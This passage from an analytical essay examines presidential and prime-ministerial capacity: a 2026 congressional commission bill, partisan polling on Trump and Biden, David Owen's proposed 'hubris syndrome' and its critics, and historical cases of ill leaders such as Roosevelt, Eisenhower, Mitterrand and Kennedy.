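On 14 April Raskin introduced a bill to create a standing body that could examine a president. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026) would give this body 17 members. The leaders of the two parties in each chamber would choose eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials, divided equally between the parties. Those 16 would elect a chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and members of the armed forces could not join.

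The commission could act only after both houses of Congress passed a resolution ordering an examination. It would then have 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 hours to report, and it could hold a refusal to be examined against him. Removing power from the president would also require the vice president's agreement.

*Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, a press release from Rep. Jamie Raskin's office, calls his bill "scrupulously bipartisan". That description fits the commission's membership rules, but all of the bill's more than 60 original co-sponsors were Democrats. The release also argues for the bill by listing Trump's threats and his insults to the pope, which gave Republicans an easy reason to see it as an attack on him. Raskin had proposed a similar commission during Trump's first term. The House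 sent the new bill to committee, where Republicans controlled the agenda.

### What partisans see

In polls, judgments of the two men closely follow respondents' party. The figures below on concealment and on Biden's abilities come from YouGov's *Half of Americans say Donald Trump is too old to be president*. Those on Trump's ability to do his job come from YouGov's *Concerns about Trump’s age and health have grown*. The last two rows come from a February 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Most Americans say Trump is growing erratic with age* (2026) and by Firstpost.

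| Share who say that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| People covered up the state of Biden's health | 44% | 90% |
| People are covering up the state of Trump's health | 81% | 11% |
| Health and age severely limited Biden's ability to lead | 48% | 88% |
| Health and age affect Trump's ability to do his job | 88% | 34% |
| Trump has become erratic with age | 89% | 30% |
| Trump is mentally sharp and able to deal with challenges | 19% | 81% |

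Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how partisans perceive the same behavior. In a 1954 study, *They Saw a Game*, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a film of a rough football game between their teams and asked them to mark every foul. Princeton students counted about twice as many fouls by the Dartmouth team as Dartmouth students did. A president's long, wandering answer is at least as open to interpretation as a tackle, and supporters can take it for a joke or a digression where opponents take it for a symptom.

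Some people also report things they don't believe. After Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of his crowd and of Barack Obama's much larger one in 2009, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. Few of them are likely to have misread the photographs, so most were presumably expressing support for Trump. Answers about a president's sharpness may also express support rather than belief, and a pollster cannot easily tell which.

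Respondents also don't all mean the same thing by words such as "erratic". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 30% of Republicans called Trump erratic and 81% called him sharp, so at least one in ten must have said both. For them, "erratic" evidently did not mean impaired. Opinion about the Iran war also divides by party. In a Quinnipiac poll, 93% of Democrats said the war was not worth it, and 75% of Republicans said it was. People who think a war is a disaster are likely to doubt the judgment of the man who began it.

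More exposure does not necessarily correct this, because most people see a president in short clips that someone else has selected. In June 2024 the White House dismissed videos of a confused-looking Biden as "cheap fakes", meaning real footage edited to mislead, and some of them were. Ten days later about 50 million people watched him struggle in an unedited 90-minute debate. In polls by CBS News and YouGov, the share of voters who thought Biden lacked the mental and cognitive health to serve then rose from 65% to 72%, a smaller change than is often supposed. The larger change was among Democratic politicians, who now expected him to lose and so had a new reason to say publicly what many voters already thought.

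Trump's supporters have not had a comparable incentive. He cannot run for president again under the Constitution, and Republicans in office risk his anger if they question his health. Even so, the Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that 66% of Republicans were very or extremely confident that Trump had the mental fitness for the job, down from three-quarters a year before. Democrats were more willing to criticise their own president, as the first row of the table shows, but Biden had left office by the time YouGov asked, so they risked little by criticising him.

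Politicians have largely exchanged positions. Comer subpoenaed Biden's doctor and called Biden's decline one of the greatest scandals in American history, but he has not made the same demands of Trump's doctor. Raskin now quotes Comer's words back at him. Fox News' *Democrats blast Trump’s Iran ceasefire, threaten 25th Amendment* noted that Democrats had refused to use the amendment against Biden. Each party can fairly accuse the other of inconsistency, but an accuser's hypocrisy doesn't show that the president is well.

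## Hubris syndrome, the proposal that power itself changes personality

The 36 clinicians who called for Donald Trump's removal in April 2026 counted grandiose beliefs and poor impulse control among his symptoms. Many powerful people behave that way without any known illness. David Owen, the former British foreign secretary who blames ill health for part of Anthony Eden's conduct at Suez, thinks that holding power can itself cause such behaviour, a change he calls "hubris syndrome". In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), a lecture to psychiatrists in New York, he says he preferred "hubris" to "narcissism" partly because leaders would find it less insulting.

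Owen first set out the idea in a medical journal in 2006, according to *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on his website, and followed it with a short book in 2007. In 2009 he and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist at Duke University, published formal criteria in the neurology journal *Brain*, based on American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. Neither of the two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis includes the syndrome.

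Under the proposal, a leader develops hubris syndrome only after holding substantial power for some time, whereas personality disorders usually appear by early adulthood. Owen excludes anyone with a mental illness or brain damage, which rules out Woodrow Wilson after his stroke. He also excludes anyone with a history of depression, because he could not reliably tell from biographies whether a depressed leader had bipolar disorder. He expects the change to fade once the leader loses power.

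### The fourteen criteria

Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome. They call five of these unique, meaning that the five do not match a personality disorder in DSM-IV, the edition of the American diagnostic manual then in use.

| Theme | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Glory and image | Sees the world mainly as an arena for power and glory; acts to look good; cares too much about image; talks in a messianic way |
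| Merging with the nation | Treats their own interests and the nation's as identical\*; uses the third person or the royal "we"\* |
| Self-confidence | Trusts their own judgment too much and despises advice; feels almost omnipotent |
| Accountability | Answers to history or God rather than to colleagues or the public; is certain of vindication there\* |
| Contact with reality | Loses touch, often while growing isolated; is restless, reckless and impulsive\* |
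| Policy | Lets moral conviction override practicality, cost and outcomes\*; neglects details, so that policies fail |

Seven of the other nine symptoms correspond to narcissistic personality disorder, one to antisocial personality disorder and one to histrionic personality disorder. A leader meets the criteria with three of the 14 symptoms if at least one is unique to hubris syndrome. In a 2008 paper, Owen had called the list tentative and set a vaguer threshold of more than three or four symptoms.

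Owen and Davidson use asterisks to mark five symptoms as unique to hubris syndrome, but the asterisk for recklessness and impulsiveness seems to be a mistake. DSM-IV lists impulsivity as the third sign of antisocial personality disorder and reckless disregard for safety as the fifth. Owen and Davidson match those two signs with a different symptom, losing touch with reality.

The threshold is also very low, since 280 different sets of three symptoms satisfy the rule, and four leaders could qualify without any two sharing a symptom. Owen defines a syndrome as a collection of symptoms found together more often than apart, but he and Davidson did not show that these 14 cluster in that way.

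### The leaders Owen named

In 2008 Owen named David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush as leaders with the syndrome. The 2009 study added Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

Owen's reasons for leaving others out are less clear. After winning re-election with 61% of the vote, Franklin Roosevelt tried in February 1937 to add six justices to the Supreme Court, which was blocking his programme. The Senate rejected the plan by 70 votes to 20, and people at the time blamed the blunder on hubris. Owen instead accepts the historian Jeff Shesol's argument that the plan was wrong but reasoned, and that many Americans agreed something had to be done about the Court. He thinks Roosevelt's sense of humour kept his hubris in check. Owen also decides that Winston Churchill did not have the syndrome, and calls him a phenomenon who fits no known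 category. Neither judgment follows from the criteria, and a sympathetic biographer could defend Blair much as Shesol defends Roosevelt.

Owen's more useful observation is that people close to a leader can restrain them. Louis Howe, Roosevelt's adviser for decades, called him a "damned fool" to his face and described his own job as supplying "the toe-holds". Howe died in April 1936, ten months before Roosevelt proposed adding justices to the Supreme Court. William Whitelaw played a similar role for Thatcher until he left her cabinet. Clementine Churchill did the same for her husband, warning him in 1940 that if he went on being so contemptuous, nobody would bring him ideas. These examples suggest that a leader's hubris depends partly on the people around them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a disorder of the leader's own personality.

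Little evidence supports the claim that the syndrome fades after office. Owen thought Bush's hubris had lessened, but he dates the start of the change to the failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, while Bush was still president. In 2010, three years after Blair resigned, Owen judged him "just as carried away by hubris as he had been in office". Chamberlain died six months after leaving Downing Street, too soon to judge whether the syndrome would have faded.

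### Tony Blair and the criteria

Blair is the best-documented of the five, and Owen dates the start of Blair's syndrome to the Kosovo war of 1999. Bill Clinton remained cautious throughout that war, and one of his staff said that Blair had "sprinkled too much adrenaline on his cornflakes". In Owen's account, the syndrome was fully developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its main result was the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Bushnell, 2014), Owen called the failure to plan for the aftermath the prime example of hubristic incompetence.

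Several criteria fit Blair well. John Chilcot's official inquiry found in 2016 that the planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein was "wholly inadequate" and that Blair had overestimated his influence over American decisions. George Joffe, one of the academics who warned Blair in November 2002 how complicated Iraq would be, remembered him replying that Saddam was uniquely evil. That is close to Owen's description of a leader whose moral conviction displaces practical questions. In 2006 Blair told a television interviewer that God and other people would judge his decision. He meets the rule because he shows three symptoms, neglect of detail, exaggerated self-belief and moral conviction, and one of them is unique to the syndrome.

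Other criteria fit Blair only if part of the evidence is left out. He told the US Congress in July 2003 that he was confident history would forgive the war, which sounds like certainty of vindication, but he was discussing what would follow if he turned out to be wrong about Iraq's weapons. His critics often repeat a line from his 2004 speech to his party, "I only know what I believe", but just before it he had said that he was as fallible as anyone else. He was also not impulsive about Iraq. He spent months seeking support at the United Nations and then put the invasion to the House of Commons, which approved it by 412 votes to 149. British intelligence shared his mistaken belief that Iraq had the weapons.

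Even a firm diagnosis would explain little about Blair's decisions in the war, because those decisions are most of the evidence for the diagnosis. Wilson's doctors, by contrast, recorded a paralysed arm and leg independently of anything he did about the League of Nations. Blair may also have changed for a simpler reason. The interventions in Kosovo and in Sierra Leone in 2000 had gone well despite sceptical advice, and a person of ordinary personality might conclude from them that force works and that sceptics are usually wrong.

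### Counting "we" and "I"

Analyzing language avoids this circularity, because a computer can count a leader's words without knowing how his policies turned out. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2014) compared transcripts from Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament for Thatcher, Blair and John Major, who served between them and whom Owen had not named. The researchers looked for words that became more or less common over time, compared the use of "we" with "I", and measured how unpredictable each leader's language was.

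The ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's terms than at any point in Major's. Unpredictability went up and down in all three, but in Thatcher and Blair it rose steadily during the periods the researchers considered hubristic. Garrard and colleagues place Thatcher's first such period after victory in the Falklands war of 1982 and another after Whitelaw resigned.

If power changes personality, Thatcher and Blair should have sounded like Major at first and drifted away from him later. Their ratio was instead higher throughout, which suggests that they brought the style with them. Some of the results also conflict, because "I" and "me" were among the words whose use rose most strongly over Blair's time in office. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) carries a university press release in which the phrase "we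 shall" becomes more frequent in both leaders, whereas in the study's abstract it becomes rarer. The comparison was also not blind, because Owen, one of the four researchers, had already decided which of the three had the syndrome.

*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) is a larger study, covering 454 short replies and interventions by four Hungarian prime ministers in parliament between 1998 and 2018. The researchers chose types of speech that were probably unscripted. They counted both pronouns and verb endings, because Hungarian speakers usually drop the pronoun and show the person in the verb ending. The table gives the share of first-person forms that were plural.

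| Prime minister and term | Pronouns | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, first (1998–2002) | 42% | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy (2002–2004) | 31% | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, first (2004–2006) | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, second (2006–2009) | 54% | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai (2009–2010) | 38% | 36% |
| Viktor Orbán, second (2010–2014) | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, third (2014–2018) | 54% | 40% |

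The increase from first to second terms is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003 for pronouns, and lower for verbs), though only two men served a second term and Gyurcsány's first-term pronoun figure is based on just 26 pronouns. The researchers expected Orbán to become hubristic after 2010, when he won a two-thirds majority and began removing limits on his power. His use of plurals rose then, but it did not rise further in his third term, when he had held that power for longer, and his verb endings moved slightly the other way.

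Gyurcsány's case is harder to explain, because his use of "we" rose more than Orbán's during a term in which he was losing power. In September 2006 a recording leaked in which he admitted that his government had lied to voters. Riots followed, and in 2008 his coalition partner quit, leaving him with a minority government. Magyari and colleagues conclude that time in office may matter as well as the amount of power. Another possibility is that a second-term prime minister has a longer record to defend and says "we did this" when the opposition attacks it.

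Speaking for a government can increase a leader's use of "we" in other ways. A leader with a large, united majority can say "we" and be believed. Major's majority was small for most of his time in office and his party was split over Europe, so he may have said "I" because he could not be sure who supported him. Magyari and colleagues cite research in which people of high status used "we" more because they were attending to the group. They also quote Orbán's phrase "we, the Hungarians of the 21st century" as a sign that he identified himself with the nation, but populists in opposition talk like that too. The study counted plurals without establishing whom each "we" referred to, and the researchers call for work on that question.

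In August 1981, Thatcher's aides also told her in a memorandum that she broke every rule of good leadership, and that she should share credit for the government's achievements by saying "we" rather than "I". Brown and James recount this in *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders* (2025) and suggest that she sometimes took the advice too far, as when she announced "We have become a grandmother". An increase in her use of "we" might therefore reflect an attempt at modesty.

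Brown and James treat "I" as the sign of an overbearing leader, whereas the British language study used "we". They examined every prime minister's speech to the annual party conference from 1946 to 2024, counting phrases such as "I decided" in which leaders claimed policies as their own. Major, the healthy comparison in the British language study, scored third highest, behind Liz Truss and Blair. Thatcher did not reach the top six. Oddly, Boris Johnson came out as more self-effacing than Clement Attlee, apparently because his speeches contained so little policy. Conference speeches are also drafted and redrafted, unlike answers in Parliament.

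Computer classifiers cannot settle whether hubris syndrome is a disorder. *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* (Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith, 2022) applied machine learning to the speech of chief executives, and supporters of the syndrome cite it as evidence that software can recognise hubris. Such a program learns to reproduce labels that people have already given the speakers, so if those people mistook a confident style for a disorder, the program will repeat their mistake.

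### Selten's case for recognition

Jean-Paul Selten, a psychiatrist at Maastricht University, wants the diagnostic manuals to consider the syndrome. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, admires Owen and Davidson's description but finds several of their criteria to be blends of different symptoms. He would replace the list with three requirements:

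- After gaining substantial power or overwhelming success, the person develops pathological personality traits, or existing ones increase markedly, without a physical cause such as brain disease.
- One of the traits is grandiosity.
- Another is irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or lack of planning.

Selten includes the third requirement because he thinks arrogant people do little harm unless they also act rashly. His version is better than the original because everyone who qualifies shows grandiosity, and the unreliable royal "we" is no longer a criterion. But he would also allow the diagnosis in someone who already has a personality disorder. An assessor would then have to judge from biographies and television alone whether a lifelong narcissist had become markedly worse in office.

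He tests the proposal against five steps that psychiatrists have used since 1970 to decide whether a diagnosis is valid. The proposal does reasonably well on clinical description. For laboratory evidence, he relies on the language studies. He finds no systematic follow-up of leaders with the syndrome, and says that anecdotes suggest their lack of self-criticism often persists, contrary to Owen's claim that it fades. Family studies are of little use because usually only one person in a family holds power. He worries most about the remaining step, telling the syndrome apart from other disorders.

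Selten thinks mania and its milder form, hypomania, are fairly easy to rule out. Owen was less sure, and The Carlat Report's *Environmentally Induced Narcissism*, a podcast episode for psychiatrists, warns that hypomania can mimic the syndrome. Narcissistic personality disorder is even harder to rule out. Selten distinguishes it from hubris syndrome by age of onset, arguing that people who already had exaggerated pride and contempt for others would struggle to win elections. That is doubtful, since voters and party members often like a candidate who seems certain. Age of onset is also a less reliable test than it seems. Owen cites research in which only about half of patients diagnosed with narcissistic personality disorder still had it at follow-up, while four out of 20 who had not met the criteria at first did so later. If ordinary narcissism comes and goes like this, a leader who becomes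 narcissistic at 55 may not need a separate diagnosis.

No one has tested whether different experts would agree on who has the syndrome. Normally, several clinicians would watch the same interview and record their diagnoses separately, but hubristic leaders are unlikely to consent to an interview. Selten concedes that a syndrome cannot claim scientific status if experts can't agree on who has it. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen points out that post-traumatic stress disorder took 20 years to be accepted and expects that hubris syndrome may take as long.

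Selten also calls for a worldwide ban on leaders holding power for more than eight years, because he believes the risk becomes extremely high after that. Owen's cases give this little support, because the limit would have come too late for most of the leaders who inspired the diagnosis. Chamberlain governed for three years and Lloyd George for less than six. Bush invaded Iraq in his third year and Blair joined him in his sixth. Of the five, only Thatcher made the decisions that ruined her after her eighth year. Term limits may still be a good idea for other reasons.

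Selten's most extreme example is Mao Zedong, who wore a bathrobe and slippers to receive Nikita Khrushchev beside a swimming pool in 1958 and began the Great Leap Forward the same year. Mao was very grandiose and reckless. The timing also fits the theory, because his long run of success came first. But that success could have misled him without changing his personality, as Kosovo may have misled Blair. Mao died in power, so no one can say whether losing it would have reversed any change in him.

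### Power, stress or temperament

Recent work attributes hubris syndrome to more than power alone. In December 2025 Cambridge University Press published a volume of essays on hubris, with a foreword by Owen. In one chapter, *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome*, Robbins (2025) proposes that chronic stress is responsible. On this hypothesis, years of leadership use up serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. The shortage combines with the leader's existing temperament and disturbs the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to weigh decisions.

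Owen had guessed at nearly the opposite mechanism. In his 2010 lecture he described an experiment on 35 patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom received a placebo. Patients' brains released dopamine when they were told they had a 75% chance of getting the real drug, but not when they were told 25% or 50%. He suggested that a leader's expectation of success might work similarly, so that power intoxicates by releasing dopamine rather than by depleting it. Both ideas could be partly true at different stages of a career, but no measurements of leaders' brains support either.

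Other contributors put more weight on who gets power. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review of the Cambridge volume, summarises an argument by Ana Guinote and Kyoo Hwa Kim that certain dispositions help people win power, which then inflates their sense of superiority and lets them act on it. This fits the known cases better than a change of personality alone. It also explains why Thatcher and Blair sounded different from Major throughout. In the same volume, Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg note that people who think too well of themselves are less prone to depression and pursue their goals more successfully, so electorates may keep choosing leaders with the trait that later causes trouble. Dennis Tourish, writing about companies, complains that researchers dwell on the pathology of bosses and neglect the organisations that encourage it.

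### Diagnosis after failure

All five of Owen's leaders are known for a failure or a fall. A fair test would also include leaders who were equally certain, ignored advice just as often and turned out to be right. It would also hide the outcomes from the assessors. Thatcher sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake the Falklands despite considerable doubt at home and abroad. If the Argentine air force had sunk a British aircraft carrier, the expedition would now be a standard example of recklessness. Because she won, Garrard and colleagues date her first hubris to the victory celebrations rather than the decision to fight.

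Owen's politics make this selection worse. He is a doctor, but he also led the Social Democratic Party, a rival to both main parties, during much of Thatcher's premiership. His judgments may be sincere and even correct, but a reader who admired Thatcher has no independent way to check them. In 2006 the psychiatrist Simon Wessely warned against attaching medical labels to people whose behaviour is merely difficult or dangerous. In 2009 Séamus Mac Suibhne argued that leaders who grow out of control are a political problem, and that it is a mistake to call this a disease. Mirko Canevaro writes in the Cambridge volume that members of the elite in ancient Athens accused their social inferiors of hubris for failing to keep their place.

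Selten seeks official recognition of the syndrome partly because it would start public discussion of whether particular leaders meet the criteria, though he names no living leader himself for fear of libel suits. The Trump and Biden disputes give some idea of how that discussion would go. His better proposal is to recruit successful young politicians and business people before anyone knows which of them will gain power or what they will do with it, and, with their consent, assess them over many years. Comparing those who gain power with those who don't could show whether power changes personality. When Selten wrote, he knew of no systematic study of how the syndrome develops over time.

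## How common impairment is, and what the cases have in common

Historians and doctors have described many sick leaders one at a time, but few researchers have counted them. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018), which examines how illness affects a leader's hold on power, reports that systematic studies of leaders' health are scarce. The famous cases cannot show how often illness impairs leaders, because writers usually write about a sick leader after something has gone wrong.

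### What the surveys counted

SciTechDaily's *Dementia, Depression, and the Nuclear Button* describes a study of 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states, which Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd published in July 2025. Eight died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. These eight had an average of 3.9 health conditions each. Another 15 may have left office partly because of their health.

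The researchers give the eight as 17% and the 15 as 38%, percentages that fit totals of 47 and 39 rather than all 51 leaders. The 47 presumably excludes four leaders who died in office of other causes, such as John F. Kennedy, and the 39 are those who left office alive. Together, the eight and the 15 make up 23 of the 51, or 45%. This is not the share of leaders whom illness impaired, because it includes people who may have worked well until a fatal heart attack and omits anyone who governed while ill but left for another reason.

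Nick Wilson of the University of Otago said that illness had probably impaired all 15 leaders who left office alive. The researchers judged this from biographical accounts, without tests of mental function, and a biographer who knows that a leader left because of illness tends to look for earlier signs of it. Some of the impairments are beyond dispute, such as that of Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister, who fell into a coma after a stroke in 2006. But the researchers did not rate the leaders' decisions or compare them with healthy leaders' decisions, so their figures cannot show that sick leaders made worse decisions.

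Jonathan Davidson, who later wrote the criteria for hubris syndrome with David Owen, led a similar review of American presidents. He and two colleagues at Duke University applied standard psychiatric criteria to biographies of 37 presidents who had left office by the end of 1974. According to Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006), they found that 18 had a mental illness at some time in their lives, most often depression. This rate of 49% was about the same as in the general population. At least ten had symptoms in office, and the researchers found evidence that the symptoms interfered with the work of almost all of them. They still concluded that mental illness in a president did not seem to have caused any national calamity.

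Franklin Pierce is the hardest case for that conclusion. He saw his 11-year-old son die in a railway accident shortly before his inauguration in 1853. Davidson says in the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president* that Pierce then gave up any real executive role while the country drifted towards civil war. But healthy politicians in Congress produced the Kansas–Nebraska Act, the law that did most to worsen the conflict over slavery during his term. Abraham Lincoln was also prone to depression and lost an 11-year-old son in 1862. Later that year he told his cabinet he felt almost ready to hang himself, but he went on to win the war. Depression alone is therefore a poor guide to how a president will perform.

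The review also shows how easily a diagnosis can be taken to explain how a president governed. History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the political "drift" of William Howard Taft's term may have come from overeating and the sleep apnoea it caused. Taft may well have been sleepy, but the drift could also have come from the split in his party.

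Surveys of living politicians avoid the problems of biography, but their results depend on who replies. Poulter, Votruba and colleagues (2019), in *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons*, sent a 12-question screening test to all 650 members. Only 146 replied, of whom 34% had probable mental ill health, twice the rate among people with high incomes. About 10% felt less able than usual to make decisions, compared with 4% of the high earners. Distress may have encouraged some members to reply and discouraged others.

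These surveys would all be more informative with a comparison group. Harvard Medical School's *Election Risk* describes a study that compared 279 elected leaders from 17 countries with 261 candidates who never held the office. After adjustment for life expectancy, the leaders lived 2.7 fewer years after their last election than the candidates did. The study measured survival, and nobody has made a similar comparison of judgment. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam found in 2005 that older leaders were more likely to start armed disputes, but older leaders are not necessarily ill.

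### Four prime ministers of New Zealand

Horrocks, Thomson and Wilson (2025) look for patterns within a single political system in *Case studies of health-impaired prime ministers in Aotearoa New Zealand*. Joseph Ward, who was 72 and diabetic, opened his 1928 election campaign by promising to borrow £70 million, which surprised his candidates. During the speech he asked his son whether the lights had failed. The promise probably won votes, but it caused him continuing trouble in office because he could not keep it. Michael Joseph Savage delayed surgery for bowel cancer to fight the 1938 election. Norman Kirk, who probably had several brief interruptions of the blood supply to his brain, swore a doctor to secrecy and died in office in 1974, aged 51.

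Robert Muldoon is the best example of a leader who was impaired and made a decision on the same night. On 13 June 1984 he argued with Marilyn Waring, a member of his party who supported a bill to make New Zealand nuclear-free. She remembered him pouring himself brandies while he swore at her. He then called an early election against the wishes of senior party officials, and slurred his words when he announced it on television. The announcement set off a run on the currency, and he lost the election. Yet even Muldoon had a political motive for calling it, because Waring's dissent was weakening his position in Parliament.

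Horrocks and colleagues find five features among the four men: hubris, secrecy, associates who covered for them, poor decisions and absence from work. Much of the evidence about Savage comes from John A. Lee, a rival who wanted his job. The researchers chose the four because illness seemed to have damaged their work. They left out the other three prime ministers they name as ill in office, Richard Seddon, Sidney Holland and Jack Marshall, because the effects were less obvious.

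### Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Mitterrand

Franklin Roosevelt was dying when he met Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin at Yalta in February 1945. *Stricken Before Election* gives his blood pressure the previous November as 260/150, about twice a healthy reading. At Yalta his pulse began to alternate between strong and weak beats, a sign of a failing heart. He died of a stroke two months later. Critics have argued ever since that a healthy president would have conceded less to Stalin over Poland and the Far East.

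Those terms can be explained without Roosevelt's illness. Soviet troops already occupied Poland. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Soviet Union to join the war against Japan, and Stalin demanded territory in return. Churchill also accepted the terms on Poland. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, recalled warning him that the Soviets could stretch the agreement on Poland as far as they liked. Roosevelt answered that he knew, but that it was the best he could do. Like Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had high blood pressure and eventually died of strokes, according to *Tyrant's End*, an article on Stalin's death.

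Roosevelt might have bargained harder over details if he had been healthier, but his illness did more obvious damage by leaving the presidency to a successor he had not prepared. Frank Lahey, a surgeon who examined Roosevelt in 1944, wrote in a secret memorandum that he doubted Roosevelt would survive a fourth term. Roosevelt still told his new vice president, Harry Truman, almost nothing about the most important matters of the war.

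Dwight Eisenhower had a heart attack in September 1955, bowel surgery in June 1956 and a stroke in November 1957. Gilbert describes him as "clearly the dominant player" in managing his illnesses and his campaign for a second term (*Eisenhower's 1955 heart attack*, 2008). But Gilbert also blames Eisenhower's poor health for damage to policy, including a war in the Middle East and a rift with three close allies (*The impact of presidential illness on the administration of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 2016).

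The dates give some support to this argument about the Suez war. On 19 July 1956, less than six weeks after Eisenhower's operation, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam, and Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the canal company a week later. At full strength, Eisenhower might have asked what Nasser would do, but he would probably still have agreed to the withdrawal, because his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, favoured it and Congress disliked the loan. Eden, who had also been seriously ill that year, started the war, and Eisenhower ended it by quickly forcing Britain and France to stop.

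Eisenhower's second term went badly in 1957, the year he had a stroke, but Time's *This Is What I Want to Do* places most of the trouble before the stroke. By then, his Treasury secretary had undercut his budget, he had sent troops to Little Rock, and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

The White House first described Eisenhower's 1957 stroke as a "chill". The next day specialists disclosed a blocked blood vessel and said it had slightly affected his speech but not his reasoning (The Harvard Crimson's *President Suffers Mild Stroke* (1957)). Eisenhower was less certain, and decided to test himself by attending a NATO conference in Paris that December and to resign if he did poorly (Time's *The World at His Bedside*). He told only his family, doctors and close associates about this plan, according to Papers Past's *Eisenhower Considered Resigning After Stroke*. He was satisfied with how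 he did and stayed in office.

Eisenhower was also the only judge of the test, so it would have been useless if he had been unaware of his impairment. But he could hear his mistakes, and years later he still sometimes reversed the syllables of a long word. His trouble with words suggests damage to the left side of the brain, whereas Woodrow Wilson's stroke was on the right and spared his speech. Eisenhower's impairment was much smaller than Wilson's, but any listener could notice it because it affected his speech.

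François Mitterrand learned that he had prostate cancer in November 1981, six months after becoming president of France, and he hid it from the public for almost eleven years. In that time he abandoned his early economic programme, accepted German reunification and helped to negotiate the treaty that created the euro. Few people attribute any of these decisions to his cancer. His doctor, Claude Gubler, concluded in late 1994 that Mitterrand could no longer do the job, but Mitterrand served until his term ended in May 1995. Gubler's account is open to question because he had signed misleading health bulletins for years.

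Mitterrand's prime minister, Édouard Balladur, came from the opposing party and ran most domestic policy by 1994, which limited the harm an unfit president could do. The most serious charge against Mitterrand in his last years concerns Rwanda, where France had backed the government whose extremists carried out the 1994 genocide. He adopted that policy in 1990, long before his doctor, Claude Gubler, thought him unfit.

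### Kennedy in 1961 and 1962

John F. Kennedy had the same chronic illnesses when he handled one confrontation with Nikita Khrushchev badly and another well. He had Addison's disease and severe back pain throughout his presidency. Barbara Perry of the Miller Center says he also had colitis, and that a physician nicknamed "Dr. Feelgood" prescribed him amphetamines.

In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev lectured Kennedy and threatened Western rights in Berlin. Kennedy told the journalist James Reston afterwards that Khrushchev had savaged him. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy resisted advisers who wanted to bomb them. He chose a naval blockade instead and settled the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

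Nick Wilson writes that poor health probably impaired Kennedy in both 1961 and 1962. His examples are the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the Vienna meeting with Khrushchev, both from 1961. He omits Kennedy's most admired performance, his handling of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

Kennedy had Addison's disease during both crises, so it cannot explain the difference between them. His acute problems did change. He hurt his back in May 1961, and Max Jacobson, the doctor who gave him amphetamines, went with him to Vienna. By late 1962 exercise had improved his back. But during the missile crisis he was taking steroids, antibiotics and drugs for his bowel, according to the historian Robert Dallek, who studied his medical records. Dallek heard no sign of impaired thinking on the recordings of the meetings.

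Kennedy's circumstances also changed. In Vienna he had to respond at once to a practised opponent, while during the Cuban missile crisis he had almost a week to hear his advisers disagree in secret before he announced anything. He had also learned from the Bay of Pigs to distrust confident experts. The injections may have hurt his performance in Vienna, but too much else differed for the comparison to show that they did. The dispute over Berlin was already under way before Vienna, as Khrushchev had issued his first ultimatum in 1958.

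### The main cases compared

The table applies the attribution questions to one important decision from each of seven presidencies, premierships or party leaderships.

| Leader and decision | What is medically documented? | Did conduct change? | Did healthy colleagues favour the same choice? | Did it pass through the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: refusing a compromise on the treaty, 1919–20 | Severe stroke, in doctors' notes | Partly; he had rejected reservations before it | Mostly no | Yes |
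| Eden: war over Suez, 1956 | High fever; stimulant and sedative, doses unknown | More in method than in aim | Many did, as did the French | Yes |
| Nixon: worldwide alert, 1973 | Distress; drunkenness that night unproven | Cannot be tested | Yes, they made it | No; he approved it afterwards |
| Mao: second purge of Deng, 1976 | ALS and heart failure; no proof of dementia | No; he had purged Deng before | Divided, and afraid to object | Yes, through his nephew |
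| Brezhnev: invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | Vascular disease and sedatives; no cognitive tests | Yes in working habits; unclear in judgment | Yes, they proposed it | He gave consent |
| Biden: withdrawal from Afghanistan, 2021 | No cognitive diagnosis | No; he had long opposed a larger war | His senior generals did not | Yes |
| Trump: threats against Iran, 2026 | No cognitive diagnosis | Cruder, but like earlier threats | They backed the war | Yes |

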